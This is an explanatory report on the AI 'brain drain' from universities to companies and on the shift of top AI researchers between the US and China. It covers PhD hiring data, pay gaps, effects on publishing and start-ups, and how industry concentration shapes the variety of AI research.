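Companies still hire most new AI PhDs, but universities account for most of the recent growth in hiring. The following table shows these graduates' first jobs in the United States and Canada, based on Stanford HAI figures.

| Year | Companies | Universities | Government | Companies' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 76 | 72 | 6 | 49% |
| 2015 | 77 | 42 | 4 | 63% |
| 2022 | 280 | 79 | 3 | 77% |
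| 2023 | 278 | 103 | 7 | 72% |
| 2024 | 288 | 145 | 9 | 65% |

Universities took 66 of the 80 additional graduates between 2022 and 2024. Stanford HAI also gives a lower industry share for 2024, 62.75%. It is based on the same 288 graduates who went to industry, but the total also includes about 17 who were self-employed, unemployed or in some other situation.

Stanford HAI argues that this trend "challenges the narrative" of a brain drain from universities to companies. But companies hired more new AI PhDs in 2024 than in any earlier year of the series, which begins in 2010. The data on first jobs also leave out later moves. A graduate who takes a university post in 2024 and joins OpenAI in 2026 still counts as a university hire. If many professors left and universities replaced them with new PhDs, the universities' share could even rise.

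The trend may already have reversed. The Computing Research Association tracks PhDs in all computing fields from a fixed group of American departments. Among graduates whose jobs the departments knew, the share going to industry fell from 63.1% in 2022 to 54.8% in 2024, then rose to 61.4% in 2025. Academia's share fell from 40.1% to 33.1% between 2024 and 2025. The industry share of AI PhDs also fell until 2024, so it may have risen again too. The rebound is somewhat uncertain because the type of job was unknown for 28% of graduates across all the American departments that responded in 2025.

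### Later departures

*Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) linked the publications of 42,000 AI researchers to US Census Bureau employment records to follow their careers beyond their first jobs. The share of these researchers working in industry rose from 48% in 2001 to 68% in 2019.

The share of academic AI researchers who left for industry each year rose from 2.2% to 3.4% over roughly the decade to 2021. If nobody returned, 20 out of 100 academics would leave within ten years at the lower rate and 29 at the higher one. In practice, about 70% of those who left stayed in industry over the following five years.

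These rates probably overstate the loss of professors. Akcigit and his co-authors count anyone who has published a paper as a researcher, including many doctoral students on a university payroll. A student who graduates and joins Google can therefore count as leaving academia. They also count every employer outside higher education, including hospitals, as "industry".

In *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship*, Gofman and Jin (2022) used LinkedIn profiles to count AI professors who left North American universities to join or found a company. They included only those who had tenure (a permanent post) or were on track for it, and found 211 between 2004 and 2018. Departures rose from one in 2004 to 40 a year in 2017 and 2018. A third of the 211 kept a university post. The true number is probably higher, because the profiles covered only about 71% of AI professors at four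 universities they checked.

The brain drain from universities to companies was growing until at least 2021, when the Census data end. The later shift in first jobs suggests that universities found it easier to recruit new PhDs for a few years, but it doesn't suggest that they got better at keeping them.

### Who leaves

Companies tend to attract researchers whose work is already influential. *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)* (Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues, 2021) used publication records to trace moves between universities and companies, and a survival model to estimate the chance that someone still in academia would leave in a given year. Researchers with more citations were more likely to leave, as were those in deep learning, the branch of machine learning that uses many-layered neural networks.

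A later study led by Jurowetzki, *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers* (2025), found that young, highly cited scholars at leading institutions were the most likely to move. Schneier on Security's *Academia and the "AI Brain Drain"* cites a 2025 model in which the most cited researchers about five years into their careers were 100 times more likely to leave in the following year than ten-year veterans with average citations. This ratio compares two extremes, and most of the younger group may still stay. If a veteran's chance of leaving were 1 in 2,000, the younger researcher's would be 1 in 20.

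In *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, a study of 150,000 computer scientists, Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026) found that papers at AI conferences predicted moves to top technology companies more strongly than moves to academic posts. Companies seem to use academic publications to help decide whom to recruit.

Counting the professors who leave understates the loss. Gofman and Jin looked at universities that lost AI professors in a given year. Between 2005 and 2011, the departing professors accounted for around 5% of all citations to their university's AI professors. By 2018, that share had risen to almost 19%. Citations are an imperfect measure of ability, since they also depend on how popular a subject is, and deep learning became very popular in those years.

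### Pay and other attractions

The pay gap between industry and academia grew fastest among the highest earners. In 2001, an AI researcher at the 99th percentile of industry pay earned $595,000 a year, compared with $301,000 at the 99th percentile in academia. By 2021, the figures were $1.94 million and $392,000, according to Akcigit and colleagues, who express all pay in 2015 dollars. Average academic pay in AI fell by 22% after inflation, though partly because the field had more doctoral students and temporary teachers, who earn less.

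Some offers have since been much higher. A comment article in *Nature*, quoted in Briefly's *Why sky-high pay for AI researchers is bad for the future of science*, says Meta reportedly offered one researcher $250 million over four years. That is $62.5 million a year, more than 20 times the 99th percentile of 2021 even after adjusting for inflation. This is a single reported offer, so it doesn't show what most researchers can earn.

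The researcher who received the offer had co-founded a start-up, so this was a case of companies competing with each other for talent rather than hiring from a university. Technology companies also spend billions on "reverse acquihires", in which they hire a start-up's star employees without buying the company. These deals create no new researchers, but they may draw people out of universities by raising what a successful professor could hope to earn by leaving.

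Other attractions are harder to measure. Jewish World Review's *AI poaching* (2026) reports that the economists Chad Jones and Anton Korinek joined Anthropic and Alexander Imas joined Google, all while on leave from their universities. (Jones published the equation for idea production discussed earlier.) Besides better pay and possibly stock options, leading AI companies can offer such academics valuable data, enormous computing resources and the chance to work on a problem that people describe as the world's most urgent. Colleagues may matter too. When Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, joined Google in 2013, two of his graduate students went with him.

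The timing of departures suggests that access to compute draws researchers to companies. Akcigit and his co-authors found that after the Transformer made large amounts of compute more useful in 2017, the rate at which academics under 40 moved to large, long-established companies rose from 2.6% to 3.8% a year, while the rate for other employers outside academia stayed at 2.6%. But large companies could also offer the highest salaries, so the rise could be due to compute, pay or both.

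### Papers, patents and influence

Akcigit and his co-authors estimated how leaving academia changes a researcher's output by comparing researchers who moved from a university to industry with those who moved between universities. They compared people of similar age in the same field and year, and measured how each group's output changed after the move.

Three years later, the researchers who had gone to industry were publishing about 65% fewer papers a year than they would have if they had followed the other group's trend. They had more than six times as many patents, but they started from a low base, and their chance of obtaining any patent in a year rose by only 6 percentage points. They also earned 63% more. The two groups had shown similar trends before the move, which makes it more likely that the move itself caused these changes.

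The comparison is better than one between people who leave and people who stay, since everyone in it was willing to change jobs. But a researcher who has lost interest in publishing may choose a company for that reason, and would have written fewer papers anywhere. The study is also a working paper and has not been peer reviewed.

The national totals fit these results. By about 2020, industry employed more than two-thirds of American AI researchers. It produced 95% of AI patents but only 32% of AI papers, up from 27% two decades earlier. A patent publishes a description of an invention but gives its owner the right to stop others from using it. Neither count includes improvements that companies keep as trade secrets.

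Jurowetzki and colleagues measured influence rather than the number of papers. They matched researchers who left academia with similar ones who stayed, and compared how their citation ranks changed. Those who left rose in rank at first, but their advantage faded over about ten years. The early rise could be due to more compute or to the attention that papers from famous companies receive. Jurowetzki and colleagues interpret the later decline as a sign that knowledge is becoming private. The 2025 study found that researchers' work tended to become less novel and less influential after they moved.

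Both studies trace people through their publications, so someone who joins a company and stops publishing disappears from the data, as Akcigit and his co-authors point out. The citation results therefore describe people who kept publishing and provide little information about researchers whose work became entirely secret. A researcher could also fall in citation rank while contributing a lot to her employer's next model.

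### The students left behind

Professors also train students, so their departure can reduce the supply of skilled people years later. In the Computing Research Association's fixed group of departments, the median program awarded about 0.45 doctorates per tenure-track professor in 2025. At that rate, a professor who leaves 20 years before retirement would have supervised about nine more PhDs. The university can avoid this loss if it hires a replacement or other professors take on more students.

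Gofman and Jin tested whether departures affect what students go on to do. They studied 504 people who graduated from 84 North American universities between 2010 and 2018 and then founded AI start-ups. In simplified form, their equation is

ln(1 + N) = university effect + year effect + β × D.

N is the number of graduates from one university in one year who later founded an AI start-up. D is the average share of the university's AI professors who left per year over the six years before those students graduated. The university effect accounts for lasting advantages, such as Stanford's closeness to investors, and the year effect accounts for changes that affect all universities, such as a boom in AI. The regression also adjusts for changes in each computer science department's ranking. The coefficient β (beta) shows whether a university produces fewer founders than usual after it loses more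 professors than usual.

For tenured professors, β was about −2.6. If the yearly departure rate rises by two percentage points, a fairly typical variation in the data, ln(1 + N) falls by 0.052, which Gofman and Jin describe as a drop of about 5% in founders. The average university in the sample produced two AI founders every three years, so it would lose less than one founder a decade. The effect on funding was larger, as an increase of 1.2 points in departures four to six years before graduation was associated with a 20% drop in early funding, or about $1.66 million per start-up. Departures by professors without tenure had no significant effect on either outcome.

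Universities do not lose professors at random, so some other change could have caused both the departures and the fall in start-ups. If a university were in decline or its city in recession, its graduates should also have founded fewer companies in other areas of information technology, but Gofman and Jin found no such drop. Local conditions are also an unlikely cause because 87% of the AI founders set up their companies in a different city from their university.

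Departures of tenured professors four to six years before students graduated had a significant effect on the number of founders, but departures one to three years before did not. Many of the affected students would have arrived after the professor had gone, which suggests that they missed the chance to learn from that professor. The timing also counts against the possibility that professors hired their best students, who then had no need to start companies. If that were the cause, recent departures should matter most, since those professors knew the students. The timing is less clear for PhD students, who often start five or six years before they graduate and may have met the professor briefly.

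Talented students might also have gone elsewhere after professors left. Gofman and Jin checked this by counting winners of prestigious fellowships among new AI PhD students, and found no decline. Their count offers little evidence about master's students, who made up about a third of the founders.

A harder alternative to rule out is that companies seeking deep-learning expertise may have hired both professors and graduates from universities that were strong in it. Graduates with excellent job offers would then have had less reason to found AI companies. Founders in other areas would not have been affected, so comparing AI start-ups with others could fail to rule this out. Gofman and Jin reply that companies should not need four to six years to notice a university's graduates, least of all at top universities, where the effect was strongest. This makes the alternative less likely but does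 not exclude it. In the final version, published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2024, Gofman and Jin still favor the loss of knowledge as the explanation.

Replacing researchers who leave seems to prevent the damage. In Simon Business School's *The AI brain drain*, Gofman says that departures had no measurable effect on start-ups when the university hired someone with similar credentials. Universities that can do this may be stronger in other ways, but the result fits the idea that students need access to an expert rather than to one particular person.

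Part-time arrangements may be worse for students than complete departures. Simon Business School's *AI Brain Drain* describes a follow-up finding that students did worse when professors joined a company but kept a university affiliation. Such professors have less time for students and may occupy a post that the university could otherwise fill. If the same applies to long periods of leave, universities that let famous professors divide their time may lose much of their teaching even though the professors remain affiliated.

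### Faster work, slower spread

The main argument that these moves speed up AI is that people do more with better equipment. If people and compute have equal weights in the previous section's formula for research effort, σ is 1, and a company has 100 times as much compute per researcher as a university, then an additional researcher adds 10 times as much research effort at the company as at the university, because 10 is the square root of 100. The real advantage could be smaller, since many academics work on problems that need little compute and some company researchers already wait for chips.

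Both companies and universities have produced major advances in AI. The Transformer came from Google, while AlexNet, the image-recognition program that demonstrated the power of deep learning in 2012, came from Hinton's group at the University of Toronto. Universities have more difficulty producing advances like AlexNet if each attempt now requires far more compute.

Whether a move speeds up AI also depends on how far the results spread. Suppose a researcher makes one improvement a year at a university and publishes it, and ten laboratories use it. At a company, she makes three a year, but only her employer uses them. If that company trains the world's best model, the best AI improves faster, but the other nine laboratories improve more slowly, and the field as a whole might too. In practice, the difference would be smaller because companies publish some of their work. Employees who change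 jobs also take knowledge with them, so bidding wars for researchers may help discoveries spread.

The number of professors who leave is small compared with the growth of AI companies. Gofman and Jin found that departures peaked at about 40 a year, spread across technology companies, start-ups and banks. Frontier developers later doubled or tripled their total staff each year. Former professors can have a large effect on the pace of AI only if they are much more productive than other recruits, or if they attract and train other people, as the émigré chemists did.

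Because a doctorate takes years, the harm to teaching appears later than any gain in research. Gofman suggests that society may be giving up long-term growth for faster innovation now. But his evidence is about start-ups, not research, and nobody has measured whether AI advances more slowly when AI professors leave.

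## Does who does the research change what gets researched?

Changing who does research, or whom researchers work among, can change what a field studies, but the best evidence comes from outside AI. After leading life scientists died, outsiders brought new ideas into their areas. After all-male American universities admitted women, professors there wrote more about gender. In AI, companies and universities study noticeably different topics. It is unclear how much of that difference arises because companies change what their researchers study, and how much because they hire people who already work on the topics the companies want.

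### How people steer a field

Researchers tend to stay close to what they already know. Zhou, Pan and Ke (2026), in *The AI research space shapes country academic performance*, sorted about 494,000 AI papers from 1990 to 2021 into 150 topics, and treated two topics as close if the same people wrote about both. A topic was more likely to become a national speciality if it was close to one the country already had. Transferable skills could explain this, since a robotics group can move into self-driving cars more easily than into translation. But the pattern could also arise if one source of money, such as a large car industry, paid for neighbouring topics together.

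Supervisors pass on their interests because students learn research by working on their supervisor's problems. A professor who trains ten doctoral students in one method produces ten researchers who know that method best. Exposure can matter in childhood too. Truffa and Wong (2024) cite evidence in *Undergraduate Gender Diversity and the Direction of Scientific Research* that children who grow up around inventors in a particular technology are more likely to invent in it themselves.

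Popular methods also offer quicker career rewards. *A narrowing of AI research?* (Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos, 2020) describes a model by the economist Daron Acemoglu in which researchers choose between improving the dominant technology and continuing to develop an alternative. In the model, researchers have strong incentives to choose the dominant technology, even when society would gain from variety.

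Suppose a researcher can either improve the dominant method, which would be worth 3 units to society, or work on an alternative with a 10% chance of one day being worth 100. The alternative is worth 10 units on average. But if it succeeds decades later, other people will do most of the work that makes it useful and collect most of the rewards. If she expects all the credit for the improvement but only a tenth of the credit for the alternative, the improvement is worth 3 units to her and the alternative 1, so she chooses the improvement.

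Employers can fund or stop work according to their commercial interests. Jurowetzki and colleagues recount that Google dismissed Timnit Gebru, a leader of its AI ethics research, in December 2020 after a dispute with managers over a paper on the risks of large language models, which were becoming an important part of Google's technology. Almost 7,000 people, including 2,695 Google employees, signed a letter supporting her. We can't tell from one case how often companies block research. A company can also steer research without blocking it, by hiring more people to work on advertising systems than on medical ones.

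Personal experience also affects what people research. Truffa and Wong cite studies showing that inventors tended to make products for people of their own gender and social background, and that research on women's health advanced as more women entered medicine. The women's health finding is only a correlation, so wider social change could have caused both trends.

### Has AI research narrowed?

Klinger and colleagues tried to measure the variety of AI research. They collected 1.84 million papers posted up to August 2020 on a large online repository of preprints (papers shared before peer review) and picked out those on AI. A program then grouped words that often occur together in the abstracts into 750 topics. The researchers dropped 193 of these, mostly for being too generic.

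A field is more diverse if its researchers spread their work evenly over many topics, and if those topics differ a lot from each other. Some measures consider only how even the spread is. One of them is the concentration index,

C = sum of pᵢ²,

where pᵢ is the share of research on topic i. Another measure, Rao–Stirling diversity, also takes into account how different the topics are:

D = sum of pᵢ × pⱼ × dᵢⱼ over all pairs of topics.

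Here dᵢⱼ is the distance between topics i and j, which is greater if papers rarely combine them. A third measure, Weitzman diversity, depends only on these distances, not on how much work each topic receives.

A hypothetical field has three topics: image recognition, speech recognition and symbolic logic (programs that follow explicit rules). Image and speech recognition are close, at a distance of 0.2, and each is 0.9 from symbolic logic.

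| Shares of images, speech and logic | Concentration | Rao–Stirling diversity |
|---|---|---|
| A third each | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| 60%, 30% and 10% | 0.46 | 0.12 |

Rao–Stirling diversity falls by almost half as researchers leave logic. Weitzman diversity stays the same, because all three topics still exist and are as far apart as before.

In the real data, evenness and Rao–Stirling diversity rose strongly after 2012 and levelled off from 2017. Weitzman diversity rose more smoothly and mostly levelled off earlier. Klinger and colleagues repeated the analysis with a broader definition of AI, a different topic program, and an equal number of papers from each year. They generally found the same rise and levelling off, and in some versions a decline. AI research had therefore clearly stopped becoming more varied by 2020, but there is only weak evidence that it had become less varied.

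These measures use shares of research, so they can miss growth in minority topics. Suppose 10% of a field's 10,000 papers are about symbolic logic. If the field grows to 60,000 papers and logic's share falls to 5%, the field looks less diverse, even though the number of logic papers has risen from 1,000 to 3,000. Klinger and colleagues acknowledge that, for this reason, they may have underestimated the range of ideas.

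Zhou and colleagues found an earlier turning point. In their sample of papers from AI journals and conferences, topics became more equal in size until about 2012 and less equal afterwards. They suggest that deep learning began to overshadow other topics. The preprints were still becoming more varied until 2017. The difference may be because the preprints include papers that apply AI in other fields. Deep learning could have crowded out other methods at specialist AI conferences while spreading to new uses elsewhere.

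Both datasets end before ChatGPT's release, so they cannot show how large language models have affected the variety of research. These models could narrow the methods researchers use while broadening the applications. For example, one paper might use a language model to read medical notes and another might use the same model to summarise court rulings. A topic program would probably put them under different topics because their abstracts use different words. The field would look varied even though both papers depended on the same model. To measure how far AI research relies on one method, researchers would have to classify methods separately from applications.

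### What companies and universities study

Companies and universities published on different topics. The following table gives examples from Klinger and colleagues.

| More common in papers involving companies | More common in other papers |
|---|---|
| Recommendation systems and advertising | Medical imaging and patient care |
| Reinforcement learning and recurrent neural networks | Optimisation methods inspired by swarms |
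| Making software run faster on graphics chips | Law and ethics |
| Inputs designed to fool AI models | Self-driving vehicles |

Much of this fits the companies' commercial interests, since internet companies earn money from advertising and recommendations. But self-driving vehicles, which could also be very profitable, were more common in papers with no company involvement.

Papers involving companies also covered a narrower range of topics. Klinger and colleagues repeatedly drew random samples of 1,000 papers with and without company authors from after 2015, and the company papers were less diverse on every measure. The evidence was weaker when they compared 188 individual organisations and adjusted for how much each had published. Companies' research was less diverse in 15 of the 18 versions of that comparison, but the difference was statistically significant at the 5% level in only 5.

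Stanford, MIT, Carnegie Mellon and Berkeley had some of the narrowest research in the data, as did Google and Microsoft, though the estimates for single organisations are very uncertain. These four universities also work with companies more than most universities do. Smaller universities in other countries seem to contribute more of the field's variety.

These differences could arise even if companies don't change what anyone studies. As the previous section described, researchers in deep learning were already more likely to leave for industry. Suppose 50 of 100 academics work on deep learning and companies hire 20 of those 50. Everyone in industry now works on deep learning, and the share at universities falls from 50% to 37.5%, but nobody has changed topic and half of the field still works on deep learning. Companies change the overall direction only if the people they hire switch topics,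 if universities fill the empty posts with more deep-learning researchers, or if students and other academics change topics because of what companies work on.

Citations offer some evidence that other researchers follow companies. Klinger and colleagues found that papers with a company author received an average of 26 citations, compared with 14 for other papers. Even after they adjusted for topic, year and the number of institutions involved, company papers received about twice as many. But a citation may only acknowledge a useful tool or a good result, and the citing author might have studied the same topic anyway.

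Free software is a more direct way to influence other researchers. Jurowetzki and colleagues point out that the first programming frameworks for deep learning came from universities, but Google and Facebook developed the ones that became most popular, TensorFlow and PyTorch. If a student can download well-tested software for neural networks but would have to write her own for another method, she has a reason to use neural networks.

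Companies accounted for only about 10% of participation in the AI preprints, but they built 96% of the largest AI models in 2021, up from 11% in 2010. On 20 standard tests of AI performance, a company, alone or with a university, had the best result 62% of the time before 2017 and 91% of the time from 2020. In a *Science* paper described by MIT Sloan, Neil Thompson, Nur Ahmed and Muntasir Wahed conclude that industry is taking the lead in basic AI research and influencing its direction. Thompson says that academics are getting "priced out".

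In many sciences, universities do most of the basic research and companies apply it. This division is weaker in AI because the same model can be both a product and a scientific advance. For example, companies started using the Transformer almost immediately. When a company decides which large models to build, it also decides much of what other researchers can study.

### When a leading scientist dies

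Eminent researchers can keep other people's ideas out of a field without trying to. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, studied 452 leading life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research. Their median age at death was 61. The researchers used a program that matches papers by content to identify 3,076 narrow subfields in which these stars had worked. They compared these with about 31,000 similar subfields whose stars were still alive. In simplified form,

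effect of the death = change where the star died − change where the star lived.

Publication trends in the two groups were similar before the deaths, so the later difference probably resulted from them.

After a star scientist died, papers by the star's former co-authors fell by 20.7%, while papers by everyone else rose by 8.6%. Because the co-authors had written only about 11% of the papers, the total rose by about 5%, though this estimate is too imprecise to rule out no change. The deaths had a clearer effect on who contributed and which ideas they used than on the amount of research.

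After a star scientist died, people who had never worked with the star produced about 38% more papers that ranked among the most cited 1%, but no more of the least cited papers. Most of the growth came from scientists who had published little or nothing in the subfield before. They worked on its central questions but drew on more recent research and on research from outside the subfield. They usually added to the existing ideas without overturning them.

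The stars do not seem to have blocked newcomers through formal power. In the five years before their deaths, only three of the 452 sat on grant review panels for the US National Institutes of Health, and only three edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues think that outsiders were reluctant to challenge a famous scientist on her own subject. Papers by non-collaborators rose by about 13% after the more highly cited stars died, but by only about 4% after the others died. Newcomers also seemed less likely to enter subfields where the star's former co-authors held influential positions. These comparisons between stars and between subfields are correlations, so they are less reliable than the main result.

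Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying their findings to fields with a different structure. Life scientists mostly work in small, fairly independent subfields. University research on AI may resemble this, but frontier developers have large teams that share enormous training runs. If a famous AI researcher retired, newcomers might feel freer to challenge her ideas, but they would still need compute to test their own on large models. A star who joins Google, unlike one who dies, can continue to attract followers and may have more money to spend on the same ideas.

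### When universities admitted women

Truffa and Wong found that researchers can also change topics because the people around them change. They studied 76 all-male American universities that began to admit women between 1960 and 1990. The universities switched in different years, so Truffa and Wong could separate the effect of admitting women from the effects of the women's movement and other national changes. Historical accounts suggest that most switched for financial reasons, as applications and student quality were falling, not because their professors wanted to study gender.

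Three to six years after all-male universities began admitting women, women made up an average of 28% of the graduating class. Truffa and Wong (*American Economic Review*, 2025) found that researchers at these universities were by then publishing 44% more papers on gender-related topics. The absolute increase was small, at about one extra paper a year for every 79 additional women students.

Hiring more women accounts for only about 6% of the increase in gender-related papers. The universities also recruited more men and women interested in gender, but much of the increase came from researchers who already worked there. These researchers, most of them men, published 57% more gender-related papers a year than they would otherwise have.

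Contact with women as students and colleagues seems to have prompted the increase in research on gender. Universities that admitted women began to offer more courses on gender, and their researchers wrote more papers with female co-authors. In psychology, where researchers often use undergraduates as subjects, the increase in research was concentrated in experiments. The increase was largest at the universities where the share of women students rose most. Truffa and Wong found no sign that changing regional attitudes or extra research funding explained it.

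The study suggests that students can influence AI research without becoming researchers. A computer scientist who teaches psychology or medical students on one of the new AI minors might take up some of their questions. Researchers who move to companies lose this contact with students and spend more time with product teams and customers, which could draw them towards commercial topics. But an AI professor who becomes interested in how the largest models behave may be unable to study them without a company's help, whereas a psychologist can often study gender with the equipment she already has.

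### Neural networks before 2012

AI researchers often cite neural networks as an unpopular method that a few people kept working on until it succeeded. Scientists had proposed networks of artificial neurons by the 1940s. But in the 1950s, many AI researchers tried to reproduce logic in computers, and in the 1980s they built "expert systems", which applied rules taken from human specialists. By then, a smaller group was developing backpropagation, the procedure that deep learning still depends on to adjust the connections in a neural network and reduce its errors.

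Zhou and colleagues found that the multilayer perceptron, an early form of today's deep networks, was the largest topic in AI papers in the early 1990s, then gradually lost its lead. Researchers such as Geoffrey Hinton kept working on neural networks, which led to AlexNet in 2012. Because the method had once been popular, preserving and improving it was easier than preserving one that few people had ever learned.

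Computers and data explain much of the timing of deep learning's rise. Klinger and colleagues cite Sara Hooker's idea of a "hardware lottery", in which a method succeeds partly because suitable chips, software and data happen to exist. Researchers had introduced many of the key ideas behind deep learning by the 1980s, but despite decades of persistence they could not use them on a large scale until the 2010s. To do so they needed graphics chips, which the video-game industry had developed for other reasons.

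Someone would probably have revived neural networks even if Hinton and the other specialists had given up in 2000. Backpropagation was in the published literature, and powerful chips and large datasets would have made it worth trying again. The delay is harder to estimate. Suppose that once the hardware exists, 20 specialists each have a 5% chance a year of a breakthrough like AlexNet. Together they would take about a year on average. Without them, 1,000 outsiders with a 1 in 2,000 chance each per year would take about two years, or about 20 years if each outsider's chance were 1 in 20,000.

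The length of the delay depends on how much of the skill was never written down. Neural networks can be hard to train, so a newcomer who followed the published instructions might have failed and blamed the method. But outsiders in the life sciences quickly produced influential work in subfields that were new to them. A delay of a few years seems more plausible than one of several decades, though a single historical case isn't enough to settle this.

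The case also provides little evidence of how many unpopular methods deserve support. People remember neural networks because they succeeded, while many other neglected methods remained neglected for good reasons. The cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum, quoted by Klinger and colleagues, hopes his own work will follow the path of backpropagation, though he thinks "it might take another couple decades". A funder in 1995 would have heard similar hopes from many researchers, with no reliable way to know which were right.

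### For and against concentration

When most researchers use the same method, they benefit from each other's improvements. If one group finds a cheaper way to train neural networks, thousands of others can use it at once. Chip designers also know which calculations to speed up, universities know what to teach, and companies can hire people who already understand their systems. Klinger and colleagues concede that some variety may have little value, such as when academics keep using an older method out of habit or because they lack the skills or equipment for a better one.

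The same advantages can trap a field in a method that turns out to be inferior. Once the chips, software and courses all suit one design, an alternative has to be much better before anyone will switch. Klinger and colleagues compare this with nuclear power, where early military demand helped establish a type of reactor less suitable for civilian use. They also argue that deep learning does not suit every purpose, since some areas have little data and doctors may need systems whose decisions they can understand.

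Alternatives can also improve the dominant method. AlphaGo, the program that defeated the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, combined deep learning with tree search, an older technique that explores possible sequences of moves. If everyone had abandoned tree search, AlphaGo's developers would have had one less idea to draw on.

Brookings' *What should be done about the growing influence of industry in AI* argues that concentration in a few companies could also reduce competition in research itself. If three companies train all the leading models and copy each other's successes, the field may test fewer ideas than if 30 did. Concentration on one method is a separate problem, though, because 30 companies could also all use the same method.

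We can estimate roughly how much progress a field gives up by pursuing alternatives to its dominant method. Suppose a tenth of the researchers who work on the dominant method move to an alternative, and ignore compute. With the parallelisation penalty λ at 0.5, progress on the dominant method slows by about 5%, because 0.9 to the power of 0.5 is about 0.95. Over ten years, the field loses about half a year of progress. Now suppose that having the alternative ready would save five years if the dominant method stalled. The move is worthwhile if the chance of a stall is more than 10%, since 10% of five years is half a year. If λ is 1, the field loses a full year and the chance must be more than 20%.

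People who disagree about concentration may therefore disagree mainly about how likely a stall is and how long recovery would take. Klinger and colleagues pointed to deep learning's trouble with situations unlike its training data and its growing need for compute. AI capabilities have kept improving quickly since then, which weakens the case for expecting an early stall. Recovery might also be quicker than in the 1990s, because AI now has far more researchers who could retrain. But they would find it easiest to move to methods close to those they know, and a stall that affected all neural networks would require a bigger change.

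Even a government that wanted more variety would struggle to achieve it. Klinger and colleagues note that officials know less about unusual research than the people who propose it, who have a reason to exaggerate its promise. Politicians who want their country to win an AI race also prefer methods that work now. Public research budgets are small compared with those of the largest technology companies, so Klinger and colleagues suggest that governments would also have to change what companies find profitable, for instance by penalising failures of AI systems or heavy use of personal data.

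## Does it matter in which country AI researchers work?

Where AI researchers work affects which country leads in AI. It affects the pace of AI worldwide only if researchers get more done in some countries than in others. China now seems to employ more leading AI researchers than the United States, because its universities train more of them and more of those graduates stay. There is much less evidence on whether the same person would achieve more in one country than in the other.

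### Where researchers train and work

The most widely used counts trace the authors of papers at NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference. For the latest, Damien Ma and Yang Binyi of the think tank Carnegie China studied 10,280 people, about 40% of the authors in 2025. InfoCom's *Η Κίνα ξεπερνά τις ΗΠΑ στην απασχόληση κορυφαίων ερευνητών AI* (2026) gives the main results, which appear below for 2022 and 2025. The 2019 figures, from an earlier study of 675 authors, appear in an article by Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*

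| Conference | Work in the US | Work in China | First degree from China | Share of those graduates working in China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 59% | 11% | 29% | 37% |
| 2022 | 46% | 27% | 46% | 57% |
| 2025 | 34% | 41% | 57% | 69% |

The published figures for 2022 differ slightly. Sheehan and Zhuang put the American share at 42%, which would mean it later fell by 8 percentage points rather than 12.

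Almost everyone in the sample who works in China also studied there. In 2025, Chinese graduates working in China made up about 39% of the authors (69% of 57%), up from about 26% in 2022. If graduates had stayed in China at the 2022 rate, the figure would have been about 32%. So roughly half of the increase came from China training a larger share of the authors, and the other half from a larger share of those graduates staying.

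Chinese graduates working abroad made up about 20% of NeurIPS authors in 2022 and 18% in 2025, so there was no mass return to China. Their share of researchers based in the United States rose by four percentage points from 2022, when it was 38% according to KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*. The number of researchers in the United States can also rise while the country's share of NeurIPS authors falls. That would have happened if the conference had at least 36% more authors in 2025 than in 2022.

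Counts of authors miss researchers who no longer publish. OpenAI and Anthropic keep their models closed, while several leading Chinese companies release theirs. If American companies are also more secretive about research, these counts understate how many top researchers work in the United States. The most elite researchers may also be distributed differently from top researchers as a whole. In 2022 the United States was still by far the leading destination for roughly the top 2% of researchers, according to MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0*.

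### The 89% figure

According to Stanford HAI, 89% fewer AI researchers and developers now move to the United States than in 2017, and 80% fewer than a year earlier. The chapter's chart shows net flow (arrivals minus departures), not arrivals alone, and the chapter gives no separate figures for arrivals.

Net flow can fall much faster than arrivals. Suppose 5,000 researchers move to a country in one year and 2,200 leave, so the net flow is 2,800. If 4,000 arrive in a later year and 3,700 leave, the net flow is 300. It has fallen by 89%, while arrivals have fallen by 20%.

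The United States had a net gain of about 312 researchers in 2025, down from a peak of about 3,900 in 2022. These totals assume that the reported 12-month averages, 26.0 for 2025 and 324.6 for 2022, are of monthly figures, as they appear to be. The 2025 gain added only about 0.1% to the 220,520 researchers already in the country, but it was still the largest of any country in the data. India had a net loss of about 200 and Canada of about 85.

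The figures come from the company Zeki, which infers where people live from the career histories they put online. Stanford HAI explains that when a profile has no recent update, Zeki assumes the person is still in the last known place. A researcher who moved in autumn 2025 and did not update her profile would still be counted in her old country. Late updates can hide both arrivals and departures, so the 2025 figure may change.

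Zeki's data also exclude people in China, which probably supplies more foreign AI researchers to the United States than any other country. It is unclear whether the data count someone who moves from China to the United States as an arrival. The exclusion also undermines Stanford HAI's statement that the United States has more AI talent than any other country, which is based on a comparison with only 20 others. City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race* cites a Digital Science estimate that China has more active AI researchers than the United States, Britain and Europe combined.

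### Who stays and who returns

Most leading Chinese researchers who were already in the United States have stayed. Sheehan and Zhuang followed up all 100 people in the 2019 sample who had a first degree from China and worked at American institutions. By 2025, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had moved to Chinese ones and three were elsewhere. Similarly, CSET found that through 2018, nine in ten Chinese nationals who earned American doctorates in AI stayed for at least five years.

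Those who returned were unusually influential. Two founded companies, two became leaders at large technology companies and five became professors at top universities. Yang Zhilin, for example, earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon and returned to found Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models.

Few AI researchers move from the United States to China. According to The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026), for every 30 Chinese AI researchers in the United States in 2025, one researcher in China had come from the United States. The ratio probably leaves out Chinese people who returned home, because the study treats the country of a person's first degree as their origin.

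The Chinese company DeepSeek shows how much a mainly home-trained workforce can achieve. Its R1 model surprised many American observers in January 2025. *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025) uses a catalogue of publications to trace the researchers who wrote the company's first five papers. Of the 201 with known affiliations, 111 had only ever been at Chinese institutions, and 49 had been at an American one, most of them for just one year.

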